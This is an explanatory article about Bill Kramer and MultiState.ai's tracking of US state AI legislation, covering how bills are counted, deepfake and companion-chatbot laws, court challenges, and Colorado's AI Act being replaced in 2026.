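# Bill Kramer and MultiState.ai on US state AI legislation

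## Who Bill Kramer is and how MultiState.ai counts AI bills

Bill Kramer is an American lawyer who follows state legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). He is Vice President and Counsel at MultiState, a government-affairs firm that businesses hire to monitor state and local lawmaking and help them respond to it. He also launched MultiState.ai, the firm's AI policy service, which offers a tracker of state AI bills and a regular email newsletter about them. Congress has not yet passed a broad AI law, so most American AI rules start as state bills, and anyone looking for a count of those bills will soon come across MultiState's totals.

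Kramer has been with MultiState since 2011. According to his staff page, *Bill Kramer*, he oversees the firm's research services, advises clients and manages coalitions and associations. Before that he worked in the US Senate, the California State Assembly and California's Legislative Counsel's office, where lawyers draft bills for legislators. He has also been deputy executive director of the Council of State Chambers, the association of state chambers of commerce, and built its policy center. He considers himself a policy generalist.

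The AI tracker was modeled on MultiState's COVID-19 State and Local Policy Tracker, a library and dashboard of government responses to the pandemic that Kramer pulled together staff to build in 2020. It was open to both clients and the public. Projects on reproductive health care and then on AI followed, according to SHRM's *Bill Kramer*, a speaker biography from the human-resources society. His title has hardly changed since 2023, when North Carolina's chamber of commerce introduced him as Vice President of Policy and Counsel (NC Chamber's *Bill Kramer*), and he appears to have kept the present, shorter version through 2026. The 2023 biography does not mention AI, but he has since become an active member of the task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state legislators and their staff.

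He speaks about the subject mostly to business and professional audiences. For example, in September 2024 he was the guest on a podcast for New Jersey accountants, NJCPA's *AI and Privacy Legislation Impacting New Jersey*, to discuss how other states' laws might influence New Jersey's policies. On the staff page, he says the point of his job is to "simplify clients' workflow".

### The firm's interest and the newsletter's authors

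MultiState earns its money from organizations that new laws might affect, and advertises 40 years of helping them "maximize opportunities and mitigate threats" in state and local policy. Part of its AI newsletter is free, and subscribers pay for the full editions, back issues and access to the firm's experts. The firm gains from a high bill count, because a company that hears of a thousand AI bills has a reason to hire someone to read them. The sales page for its tracking service, *Track Artificial Intelligence legislation in real time*, opens with the hundreds of bills already before the legislatures.

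That is a reason to look at how MultiState arrives at the number, though hardly proof that the number is wrong. The newsletter has also played the number down, which a firm trying to alarm its customers would not have done. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) says that most state AI laws are "not very substantive" or put no mandates on the developers who build AI systems or the deployers who use them.

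It is less clear who writes the AI newsletter than who launched it. MultiState publishes the issues under the byline "MultiState Associates" and names no individual writer. Kramer writes *Morning MultiState*, the firm's weekly newsletter on general state politics. MultiState's *Technology & Privacy* page credits the work that "undergirds" MultiState.ai to Max Rieper, the firm's director for technology and privacy policy, who once evaluated state programs for the Kansas Legislature. In the site map that MultiState publishes for search engines, twelve issues from 2025, between volumes 64 and 80, have a lead picture with a first name in its file name. The name is Max in seven, Bill in three and Kim in two. File names are weak evidence of authorship, but these are consistent with several people taking turns writing the newsletter. Its opinions are best read as the firm's, and as Kramer's only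 where he signed them or expressed them elsewhere.

### How a state bill becomes law

A bill begins when a legislator files it, in some states well before the session opens. By 20 November 2026, Texas lawmakers had filed over 30 AI-related bills for a session that starts on 12 January 2027, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026). A committee then hears the bill, amends it or lets it die. If the full chamber passes it, the bill goes through much the same steps in the other chamber (Nebraska has only one). Once both chambers agree on a single text, the bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. In most states it also becomes law if the governor does nothing before a deadline.

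Bills fail at each of these points. In 2024, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, SB 2, passed the Senate but stalled in the House because Governor Ned Lamont did not support it. That September, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, after it had passed both chambers. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* covered both defeats and reported that the Connecticut bill's sponsor, Senator James Maroney, was already working on a new version for the next session. Sponsors reintroduce failed ideas under new bill numbers, and each new bill adds to the count. In California's 2026 session, fewer than half of 96 AI-related bills passed both chambers.

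Two legislative customs further complicate the count. One is carry-over, which in many states keeps a bill that has not passed in the first year of a two-year term alive in the second. In other states the bill dies and its sponsor must reintroduce it. When the think tank Free State Foundation (2026) described the bills before the states in March 2026, it included S7263, a New York bill from 2025 on harm from chatbots. A tracker can count such a bill in 2025 alone or in both years. If it counts the bill in both, anyone who adds the yearly totals will count it twice.

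The other custom is the companion bill, the same text filed in both chambers so that each can start work at once. New York's 2025 law on the most powerful models, the RAISE Act, therefore has two numbers, AB 6453 and SB 6953. Normally, at most one bill in a pair becomes law. If 1,000 bills include 200 pairs, they contain 800 separate proposals, and 120 laws would mean a success rate of 12% per bill but 15% per proposal. MultiState lists the RAISE Act as one law, but it is unclear whether its total of bills introduced counts a pair as one or two.

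### How MultiState builds its total

MultiState's count starts with its work for clients, each of whom is assigned a policy expert who reads bills with that client's concerns in mind. Analysts categorize every bill and summarize each version of it. This is slow but useful, because a bill can keep its title after losing most of its content. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, for example, lost many of its duties for private companies before it passed. MultiState also uses a large language model custom-trained for tracking, which draws on its experts' knowledge. The firm's sales material does not include the model's error rate or a description of how work is divided between the model and the analysts. Each client follows the results in its own database.

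MultiState explains on its tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, that its public list combines clients' different ideas of what "AI" covers under a broad definition, with dozens of subtopics. A bill therefore probably needs to concern only one type of client to be included. A carmaker might care about self-driving trucks and a retailer about facial recognition, and the public total includes both kinds of bill, along with study groups and budget items.

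As a result, very different laws count equally. A Mississippi law on an AI task force (SB 2426), a Connecticut law that allows tests of autonomous vehicles (SB 1377) and the RAISE Act each count as one AI-related law. New York's S-3008C also counts as a single bill, though it contains both rules for companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with the user, and a disclosure rule for prices that an algorithm sets from personal data.

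MultiState keeps a second, more selective count of what it calls major actions, which includes regulations and executive orders as well as laws. At the end of 2025, the count for all years was 271, with California first at 38 and Texas second at 16. MultiState presumably excludes some minor laws, since it counts 243 laws in 2024 and 2025 alone, but it uses its own judgment to decide which laws are major.

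### The yearly totals

The figures below are MultiState's, apart from the last column, which divides laws by bills.

| Year | AI-related bills introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | under 200 | no total given | – |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 or 145 | 11.9% or 12.0% |
| 2026, to March | 1,561 | year incomplete | – |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of bills rose by 90% and the number of laws by about 46%, so a smaller share of bills became law. MultiState's rule of thumb is that under 15% of bills become law on average, so 2024 was slightly above the norm and 2025 was below it.

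Some of the growth comes from the calendar. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and a few more legislatures in session will produce more bills regardless of interest in AI. MultiState found AI-related bills in 45 states in 2024 and in all 50 in 2025. The same four states had no regular session in 2026, which makes that year's figure more striking, but 2026 is also the second year of many two-year terms, when carried-over bills can raise the total. By June, the law firm Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) put the number of bills under consideration at more than 1,500.

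MultiState's totals also change after publication. In early October 2024, the newsletter reported 694 bills for the year, 90 of them enacted. The final figure on the tracker page is 635, and the newsletter's review of 2025 gives 634 for 2024. The number of bills introduced in a year can't fall, so MultiState must have removed or merged about 60 entries, perhaps because they had little to do with AI or duplicated others. The lower total raises the share of bills enacted from 14.3% (99 laws out of 694 bills) to 15.6%.

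MultiState's count of AI laws for a given year tends to rise over time. For 2025, *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* gives 136 in November, *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 144 the following January, and the tracker page gives 145. Most of the increase is ordinary, since governors sign bills until the end of December. Other discrepancies are errors made in haste. The October 2024 issue reports that Newsom signed 13 AI bills after signing 7 earlier in the month, but gives the total as 18 instead of 20. None of this changes the trend, but a figure from a single issue needs its date attached.

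### Why other trackers get different numbers

The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection, counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025, about a sixth of MultiState's total. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) deliberately counted only the bills most likely to impose requirements on companies. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce training and public education. Those exclusions remove much of the legislation on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the subject of nearly half of the 2025 laws MultiState counted. The researchers kept bills on government use of AI if the rules would probably apply to private vendors. They also cited larger totals, including MultiState's.

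Gluck and colleagues put the enacted share at about 9%, or 20 bills. Bills that impose duties on industry are probably harder to enact, since few lobbyists fight a study group, but the gap between this figure and MultiState's 12% is weak evidence of that because the two are based on different definitions of success. Gluck and colleagues counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it, and nine of their 20 were still awaiting a governor's decision. The eleven that governors had signed come to about 5%. Newsom vetoed one of the bills they listed as enacted, California's SB 7 on automated decisions at work, that same month.

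Trackers of AI bills can disagree widely. NCSL counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025, up from 86 in 2023, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. That is nearly three times the Future of Privacy Forum's number for what sounds like the same category. Free State Foundation reported that NCSL's broader list had just over 800 bills on 20 March 2026, while MultiState counted 1,561 for that month. A wider definition and carried-over bills could each explain part of that gap, though it is hard to tell how much.

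Law firms narrow the list to suit their clients. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) omits government use, insurance, education, deepfakes and elections, among other subjects, while Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers five states and lists a pair of companion bills as one entry. Even within a single state, the count depends on how an AI bill is defined. CAID (2026), a tracker of Colorado's legislation, lists 108 "AI-related" bills but only 38 "core" ones, which have AI as their main subject.

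Counts of laws agree much more closely than counts of bills, differing by about 10% for 2025. MultiState has 145, a Stanford report that Goodwin cites has 150, and New York University's Center on Technology Policy has 159, with 37 data center laws counted separately. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, the center's director, Babwah Brennen (2026), counted 109 AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Twenty-nine states had passed at least one, down from 39. States were therefore passing laws slightly more slowly, even though MultiState's total of bills was well above the previous year's. About three-quarters of 2025's laws had passed by July. If the same share passes by July in 2026, the year would end with about 143, though California, which signs most of its bills in the autumn, could easily raise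 that number.

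## How MultiState sorts state AI laws: deepfakes, government use and chatbots

MultiState classifies each state AI law by what it regulates (people's conduct, a particular use of AI, or the AI model itself) and by who must comply (developers, deployers or public bodies). Using these categories, it finds that about four in five of the AI laws states passed in 2025 put no duty on private companies that build or use AI.

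### Conduct, use or model

MultiState took the first question from Dean Ball, who in May 2024 was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute generally skeptical of regulation. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, described three approaches. Under model-level regulation, government formally oversees and approves the most powerful AI models. Under use-level regulation, it writes separate rules for each setting where people might use AI, such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Under conduct-level regulation, the technology mostly doesn't matter. Government treats fraud the same whether or not the fraudster used AI, and lawmakers update existing law only where it is too burdensome or misses a new crime.

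Ball argues in the post for the conduct-level approach. His example is the EU AI Act's ban on AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, though a person can lawfully do the same by looking at someone's face. OpenAI had just demonstrated GPT-4o by asking it to guess a researcher's emotional state through a phone camera. Ball was responding to Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who had argued that rules on "use" or "risk" often end up broader than rules aimed at the technology. Someone, evidently Hammond, replied under the post that the emotion ban supports Hammond's argument and doesn't weaken the case for overseeing only the labs whose models pass a computing threshold. That seems right, because Ball's example counts against use-level rules but not against model-level ones.

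MultiState adopted the scheme later that month in *Three Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, whose unnamed writer admitted having "struggled to differentiate between use and conduct regulations". The firm applies the labels more loosely than Ball did. For instance, it filed the duties that Colorado's AI Act places on developers under model-level regulation, although Colorado doesn't require approval for models. A single law can also regulate both conduct and use. Utah's AI Policy Act confirms that using AI is no defense to a consumer protection claim (conduct), and it requires certain licensed professionals to tell people when they are interacting with AI (use).

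Four laws show how the answers to the two questions combine.

| Law | What it does | Level | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina HB 3424 (2024) | Adds electronically morphed images to the child pornography law | Conduct | Anyone |
| Nebraska LB 77 (2025) | Stops health insurers' reviewers from denying care on an algorithm's output alone | Use | Deployers |
| California SB 524 (2025) | Makes police disclose when AI wrote all or part of a report | Use | Public bodies |
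| California SB 53 (2025) | Makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework | Model | Developers |

Nebraska's law imposes no requirements on the software's maker. A reviewer may consult the algorithm but cannot rely on it alone to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. SB 53 is the weakest match in the table because it requires disclosure, not the regulatory approval in Ball's definition.

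### The 2025 laws by type

In its January 2026 review, MultiState divided the 144 laws it had found for 2025 into four groups.

| Group | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | 47% |
| Duties on public-sector use only | 22 | 15% |
| No mandate | 27 | 19% |
| Mandates on private developers or deployers | 28 | 19% |

The last group, private-sector laws, matters most to MultiState's clients, and the firm had already broken it down two months earlier. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) divides the 26 private-sector laws the firm had identified by 21 November into "broad" laws, which apply across the economy, and "narrow" ones, which apply to one industry or type of product.

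| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 | 6 |
| Deployers | 1 | 15 |

The typical mandate of 2025 was a narrow rule for businesses that use AI. Five of the 15 narrow deployer laws concern health care, three chatbots, two sexual deepfakes and two pricing algorithms. The other three each cover a different subject. Nevada, for example, prohibits public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut service in an emergency, and California requires food delivery platforms to give customers a way to reach a human. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor had not yet signed in November, is one of the two laws that MultiState had added by January.

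Some laws belong in two of the four groups, but MultiState must have put each law in only one, because the groups add up to exactly 144. Texas SB 441 is in the deepfake group, but it also requires AI apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request, which is a mandate on private companies by any ordinary reading. Two other laws on sexual deepfakes, California AB 621 and Texas HB 581, are among the private-sector mandates. Both the 67 and the 28 are therefore best read as minimums.

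MultiState first uses Utah SB 332, which extends the AI Policy Act, as the simplest example of a law without private-sector mandates, but then lists it as the year's only broad mandate on deployers. California AB 316, one of four laws in the "broad developer" category, is also an odd fit. It stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, which could matter a great deal in court but creates no work for compliance departments.

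According to the November report, MultiState counts a pair of New York companion bills as two bills when legislators introduce them but as one law when they pass, which makes the state's success rate look lower than it is.

### What legislators introduced and what passed

The mix of subjects is quite different among bills than among laws. In October 2025, MultiState broke down the 1,102 AI-related bills it had tracked that year in *Morning MultiState*, Kramer's general newsletter. Deepfakes were the subject of 320, or 29%. Another 33 were broad consumer protection bills similar to Colorado's law. MultiState had predicted in January that these would be the focus of the year, but none became law. AI safety, the subject that took up the most newsletter space, accounted for about a dozen bills in nine states, or about 1% of the total. Those bills included SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became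 law.

Deepfake bills were also much more likely to pass than most AI bills. By August, 68 of 301 deepfake bills (23%) had become law, compared with less than 11% of all AI bills and 9 of 83 health care bills, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*. In mid-2024, about half of just over 600 AI bills concerned deepfakes, so the number of deepfake bills hardly changed between the two years. Almost all of the growth in AI bills in 2025 came from other subjects, where bills usually fail.

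MultiState's count of deepfake laws fell from 68 in August to 65 in November, then rose to 67 in January. Signed laws don't normally disappear, so MultiState may have moved a few into the private-sector group when it began assigning each law to a single category. The August issue also counts 68 laws on sexual deepfakes specifically, which would mean the total included no other kind of deepfake law.

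### Sexual deepfakes

MultiState's *Most States Have Enacted Sexual Deepfake Laws* explains why these bills pass so easily. Legislators can see the harm, there have been distressing cases at local high schools, and the drafting is simple. Most states already had a "revenge porn" law against sharing intimate images without consent, so a bill only had to add AI-generated images to it. Legislators can amend laws on child sexual abuse material in the same way. This is conduct-level regulation that places no requirements on AI companies, so they have little reason to lobby against it.

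Virginia passed the first state law on sexual deepfakes in 2019, and California followed the same year. By late June 2024, MultiState counted 27 states with such laws. Of these, 13 protected adults from nonconsensual images, 8 covered only images of children and 6 did both. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* put the number of states at 46 in January 2026. With so few states left without a law, further growth will have to come from new kinds of requirements. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 already requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones, and MultiState has suggested that states could also require watermarks or other proof of origin in AI-generated audio and video.

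### Election deepfakes

Laws on election deepfakes are less common and legally much weaker. They typically cover realistic fake media of a candidate and let campaigns distribute it with a disclaimer. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, from July 2026, counts 31 states with such laws. Most of the laws with a time limit apply during the 90 days before an election, though Texas uses 30 days. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer. Colorado requires the file's metadata to include the tool used to make the fake and the date and time it was created.

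Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) supports the count. It cites National Conference of State Legislatures figures showing that 29 states have laws in effect and that courts have permanently blocked the laws of two more, California and Hawaii.

Indiana provides an early example of how a disclaimer law works. In autumn 2024, Mike Braun's campaign for governor ran a television ad with a doctored image of his opponent's supporters. State law lets the person depicted sue over an undisclosed deepfake, and the campaign later added a disclaimer.

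The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) went further, prohibiting anyone from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content, with malice, in the 120 days before an election. "Malice" here meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The ban continued for 60 days after the election for fakes of election officials or voting equipment. Satire was legal only with a label, which in a video had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. Anyone who saw the content could sue.

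Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos under the name "Mr. Reagan", challenged the law at once. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of it on 2 October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom signed it. The satirical site The Babylon Bee later joined the case, and Mendez made the block permanent in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

Mendez reasoned that AB 2839 singled out speech by its subject and punished fakes that might hurt a candidate while leaving flattering ones alone. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in First Amendment law, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest. Robocalls imitating President Biden had told New Hampshire voters to stay home in the 2024 primary. But in his view,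 the state could have targeted only false statements about when, where and how to vote, let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue, or relied on defamation law and fact-checking. California's expert said deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to catch up, but Mendez found too little evidence that the alternatives would fail. He also held the law unconstitutionally vague.

Some of this reasoning could apply to other states' laws. Alabama's 2024 law also targets deceptive media likely to harm a candidate, so it is open to the same complaint about flattering fakes. But it permits such media with a disclaimer, and a federal trial judge in California can't bind courts in Alabama.

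MultiState got AB 2839 wrong at first. Its October 2024 issue described it as a law that makes online platforms label and block political deepfakes. Those duties come from AB 2655, the California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024*, which was signed the same day. AB 2839 expressly puts no liability on "interactive computer services", the legal term that covers platforms. The newsletter's list of new laws gives the number AB 2839 twice, with two different descriptions, so this was probably a slip that was then repeated in the item on the injunction. A platform that relied on that item would have thought the judge had just suspended its new duties, but Mendez did not strike down AB 2655 until August 2025, and he did so on other grounds. The district court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that the law conflicts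 with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

The July 2026 issue correctly distinguishes the two laws. But it mentions only the preliminary injunction against AB 2839, even though the court had granted a permanent one almost a year before publication, and its summary attributes the California rulings to the First Amendment without mentioning Section 230.

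### Government use

Rules for government's own use of AI tend to pass more often than rules for business. By August 2025, 13 of the 64 bills on the subject had become law, in seven states. Texas, the most active, set up a division to help agencies adopt AI, required training for certain state employees and ordered an inventory of the AI systems the state uses. The state's best-known AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, is another case where MultiState's categories overlap. MultiState discussed it in August as a law on state use and in November listed it among the broad mandates on developers. Both labels are reasonable, since the final text restricts public bodies most but also contains prohibitions that apply to everyone.

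Two California bills suggest that a governor is more likely to accept a disclosure rule than a temporary ban. SB 524, which became law in 2025, lets police departments keep using AI to write reports if they disclose it. SB 892, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to write a purchasing standard for automated decision tools and banned agencies from using such tools until the standard was in place, however long that took. That year Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have stopped state and local agencies from contracting with call centers that use AI. MultiState saw the two vetoes as part of a pattern of Newsom rejecting bills that made it harder for government to use AI.

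### Chatbots

In January 2026, MultiState predicted that chatbots, especially companion and mental-health ones, would be a major focus of the year's sessions and that legislators would present their bills as child protection. Its *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* divides existing rules by what they regulate. Disclosure laws make a business tell customers they are talking to a machine. Maine's, for instance, applies to any chatbot used in commerce that might mislead a reasonable consumer. Professional-services laws limit what a chatbot can do in a licensed field. In Illinois, a therapist can't let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but prohibits them from selling users' identifiable health information.

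Companion-chatbot laws come closest to regulating the design of a product. California's 2025 law, SB 243, is the model for many of them. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it isn't one. The operator also needs a protocol for handling talk of suicide or self-harm. When the user is a minor, the operator must remind them every three hours to take a break and must take measures against sexual content. Customer service bots, video game characters and voice assistants are exempt.

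MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, from June 2026, compares the laws passed since. All of them require disclosure, and all require a referral to crisis services such as the 988 hotline when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. Georgia and Washington also require a referral for eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island require one for threats to other people. The laws differ more on how often they require reminders.

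| Reminder that the user is talking to AI | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours, minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Most states also restrict chatbots from engaging in romantic role-play with minors, emotionally manipulating them, or claiming to them to be human or sentient. The main disagreement is over how an operator identifies minors. Babwah Brennen, writing in Tech Policy Press, found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

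The forecast was right by any count, but it was also fairly safe, since California and New York had just passed companion-chatbot laws and Babwah Brennen's center had made the same prediction. The child-safety exception in President Trump's executive order against state AI laws also helped. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* credits it with opening the way for both Republican and Democratic states.

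MultiState reported that twelve states had enacted companion-chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. Babwah Brennen counted fourteen by 1 July, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. MultiState names only eleven of its twelve states, and those include California and New York, whose laws dated from 2025. Without them, its total for 2026 is at most ten, which is at least four fewer than Babwah Brennen's. Babwah Brennen's count excludes the 2025 laws but includes "similar" ones. It also ran slightly later, when a Hawaii bill that MultiState had listed as awaiting signature could have become law. These differences don't clearly explain the gap.

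By the end of October, California and New York had both joined the 2026 list. Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that the bills Newsom signed in September included limits on chatbot sessions. Chatbot developers in California must also publish an annual assessment of the risks to children and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

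New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter law on 28 October. It bans 12 categories of chatbot features for users under 18, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must check ages by more than one method, and that at least one method can't depend on government identification. Violations can cost up to $25,000. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives companies about nine weeks to comply.

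## Colorado's AI Act and federal attempts to block state AI laws

Colorado's SB 205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first state law to regulate AI across most of the economy. Legislators postponed it in 2025. It was the only state law President Trump named in his December 2025 order against state AI regulation. In May 2026, before SB 205 took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower law.

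### What SB 205 required

The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists decisions on education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An employer that used software to rank job applicants would be a deployer of a high-risk system, and the company that built the software would be its developer.

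Developers and deployers both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. The word "impact" matters because a ranking tool can reject one racial group far more often than another even if it isn't given applicants' race. Developers also had to give documentation to deployers, the attorney general and the public. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact, tell people when a system was a substantial factor in a decision about them, and let them correct their data and appeal to a human. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from much of this, and only the attorney general could enforce the law.

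MultiState's *Colorado Governor Receives Landmark AI Bill* traced the text of Colorado's bill to Connecticut's SB 2. The sponsors, Robert Rodriguez in Colorado and James Maroney in Connecticut, had co-chaired a multistate working group on AI. *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024), from the privacy group EPIC, also found that the bills closely matched. According to MultiState's *Colorado Moves to Scale Back Landmark AI Law Amid Industry Pushback* (2026), industry was busy trying to stop Connecticut's bill while Colorado passed its own in the last two days of the session. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that Governor Polis signed it "with reservations" and asked for changes before it took effect.

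### The failed forecast for 2025

By January 2025, Maroney was leading regular video calls with legislators from nearly every state. MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) predicted that they would introduce similar bills in at least a dozen states and had already found 11 bills in seven states. It said there was "a decent chance" that at least one would become law and take effect soon.

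None of the year's 33 such bills became law in close to its original form. Virginia's HB 2094 passed the legislature, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March. Connecticut's Senate passed a new SB 2 after removing many of the documentation requirements and duties to reduce discrimination, but the bill died in the House. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a much weaker successor to a bill on MultiState's January list, came closest to success and took effect in January 2026.

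On 7 October 2025, *Morning MultiState* acknowledged that these bills had not been the year's focus after all and had "failed to gain traction". But MultiState had also warned that January that they would be "only a fraction" of the bills debated.

The October article gave little explanation for the failure except that even Colorado had delayed its law. In the 16 December issue, MultiState (2025) called Colorado's experience "one reason" that no other state had followed. That is plausible, since legislators elsewhere were being asked to copy a law that its own governor wanted to change. In May, the AI newsletter had also described momentum shifting against AI regulation nationwide. Volume 100, from 2026, attributes the slowdown to White House pressure and legal challenges, but these can explain little of what happened in 2025. Virginia's bill was dead before House Republicans published their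 plan to block state laws, and both the executive order and the lawsuit against Colorado came after that year's main sessions.

### How Colorado replaced its law

Rodriguez first tried to amend SB 205 in spring 2025 with SB 318. MultiState's *Colorado Proposes Narrowing of Landmark AI Law* (2025) explained that the bill would have kept impact assessments but dropped the duty of reasonable care and limited "algorithmic discrimination" to violations of existing anti-discrimination law. It would also have covered only systems that were the "principal basis" for a decision, and at first exempted businesses with up to 500 employees from several requirements.

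Neither side liked SB 318. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said industry had got nearly everything it wanted, but that this might be the best deal available. Bryan Leach, who runs the coupon company Ibotta, said the bill would further damage Colorado's reputation with business. The bill failed. Polis then called a special session, partly to deal with the law, but several competing bills also failed there. Legislators only moved the law's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

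A working group that Polis set up in October 2025 published a replacement for SB 205 on 17 March 2026. In April, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop SB 205, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026), the US Justice Department joined the case with its own claim, based on equal protection.

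On 27 April, a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law, at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls this a temporary restraining order, which readers might wrongly take to mean that xAI had won an argument. The pause also covers any replacement law from the same session and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a new request from xAI to block enforcement. The company had until 11 June to file that request.

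Rodriguez introduced SB 189 about two weeks before the session ended. The bill closely followed the working group's text and passed both chambers by large majorities. Polis signed it on 14 May. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it.

MultiState's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revised AI Law After Years of Debate* (2026), volume 100 of the newsletter, compared the old and new duties when the bill appeared. The table below adds to that comparison with details from the final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

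| | SB 205 (2024) | SB 189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Automated technology that "materially influences" one |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Risk management program | Required of deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Required of deployers | Removed |
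| Developer's documentation | For deployers, the attorney general and the public | For deployers only |
| Notice to consumers | Required, with detailed disclosures | Required, but a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Correction of data; appeal with human review | Explanation within 30 days; correction of data; human review where "commercially reasonable" |

SB 189 also drops legal services from the list of covered decisions. Under the new law, an employer can post a general notice that it uses software to rank applicants. If the software contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then correct false data and ask for a review by someone who is trained for the task, can overturn the decision, and doesn't simply accept the software's output. But the employer doesn't have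 to correct the software's score.

### Was the narrower law an improvement?

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticizes the loss of the duty of care, risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It also objects that many industries are exempt and that individuals can't sue, though they couldn't under SB 205 either. Rodriguez told a committee that he was "not happy" with his new bill. He blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on lobbying, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

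One argument for narrowing the law is the cost of complying with it. Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed SB 205. Small businesses told a state task force that they couldn't tell which customer interactions the law would cover. The compromise also had support outside industry. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a consumer group, served on the working group and urged legislators not to upset a deal in which all sides had made concessions.

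Under a provision of SB 189 that EPIC's summary leaves out, the developer and deployer share liability according to their fault if an automated decision breaks Colorado's anti-discrimination law. Neither can use a contract to shift its own liability to the other. Vivek (2026) explains in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the legislature, that a developer generally isn't liable if the deployer used the tool in a way it wasn't meant for.

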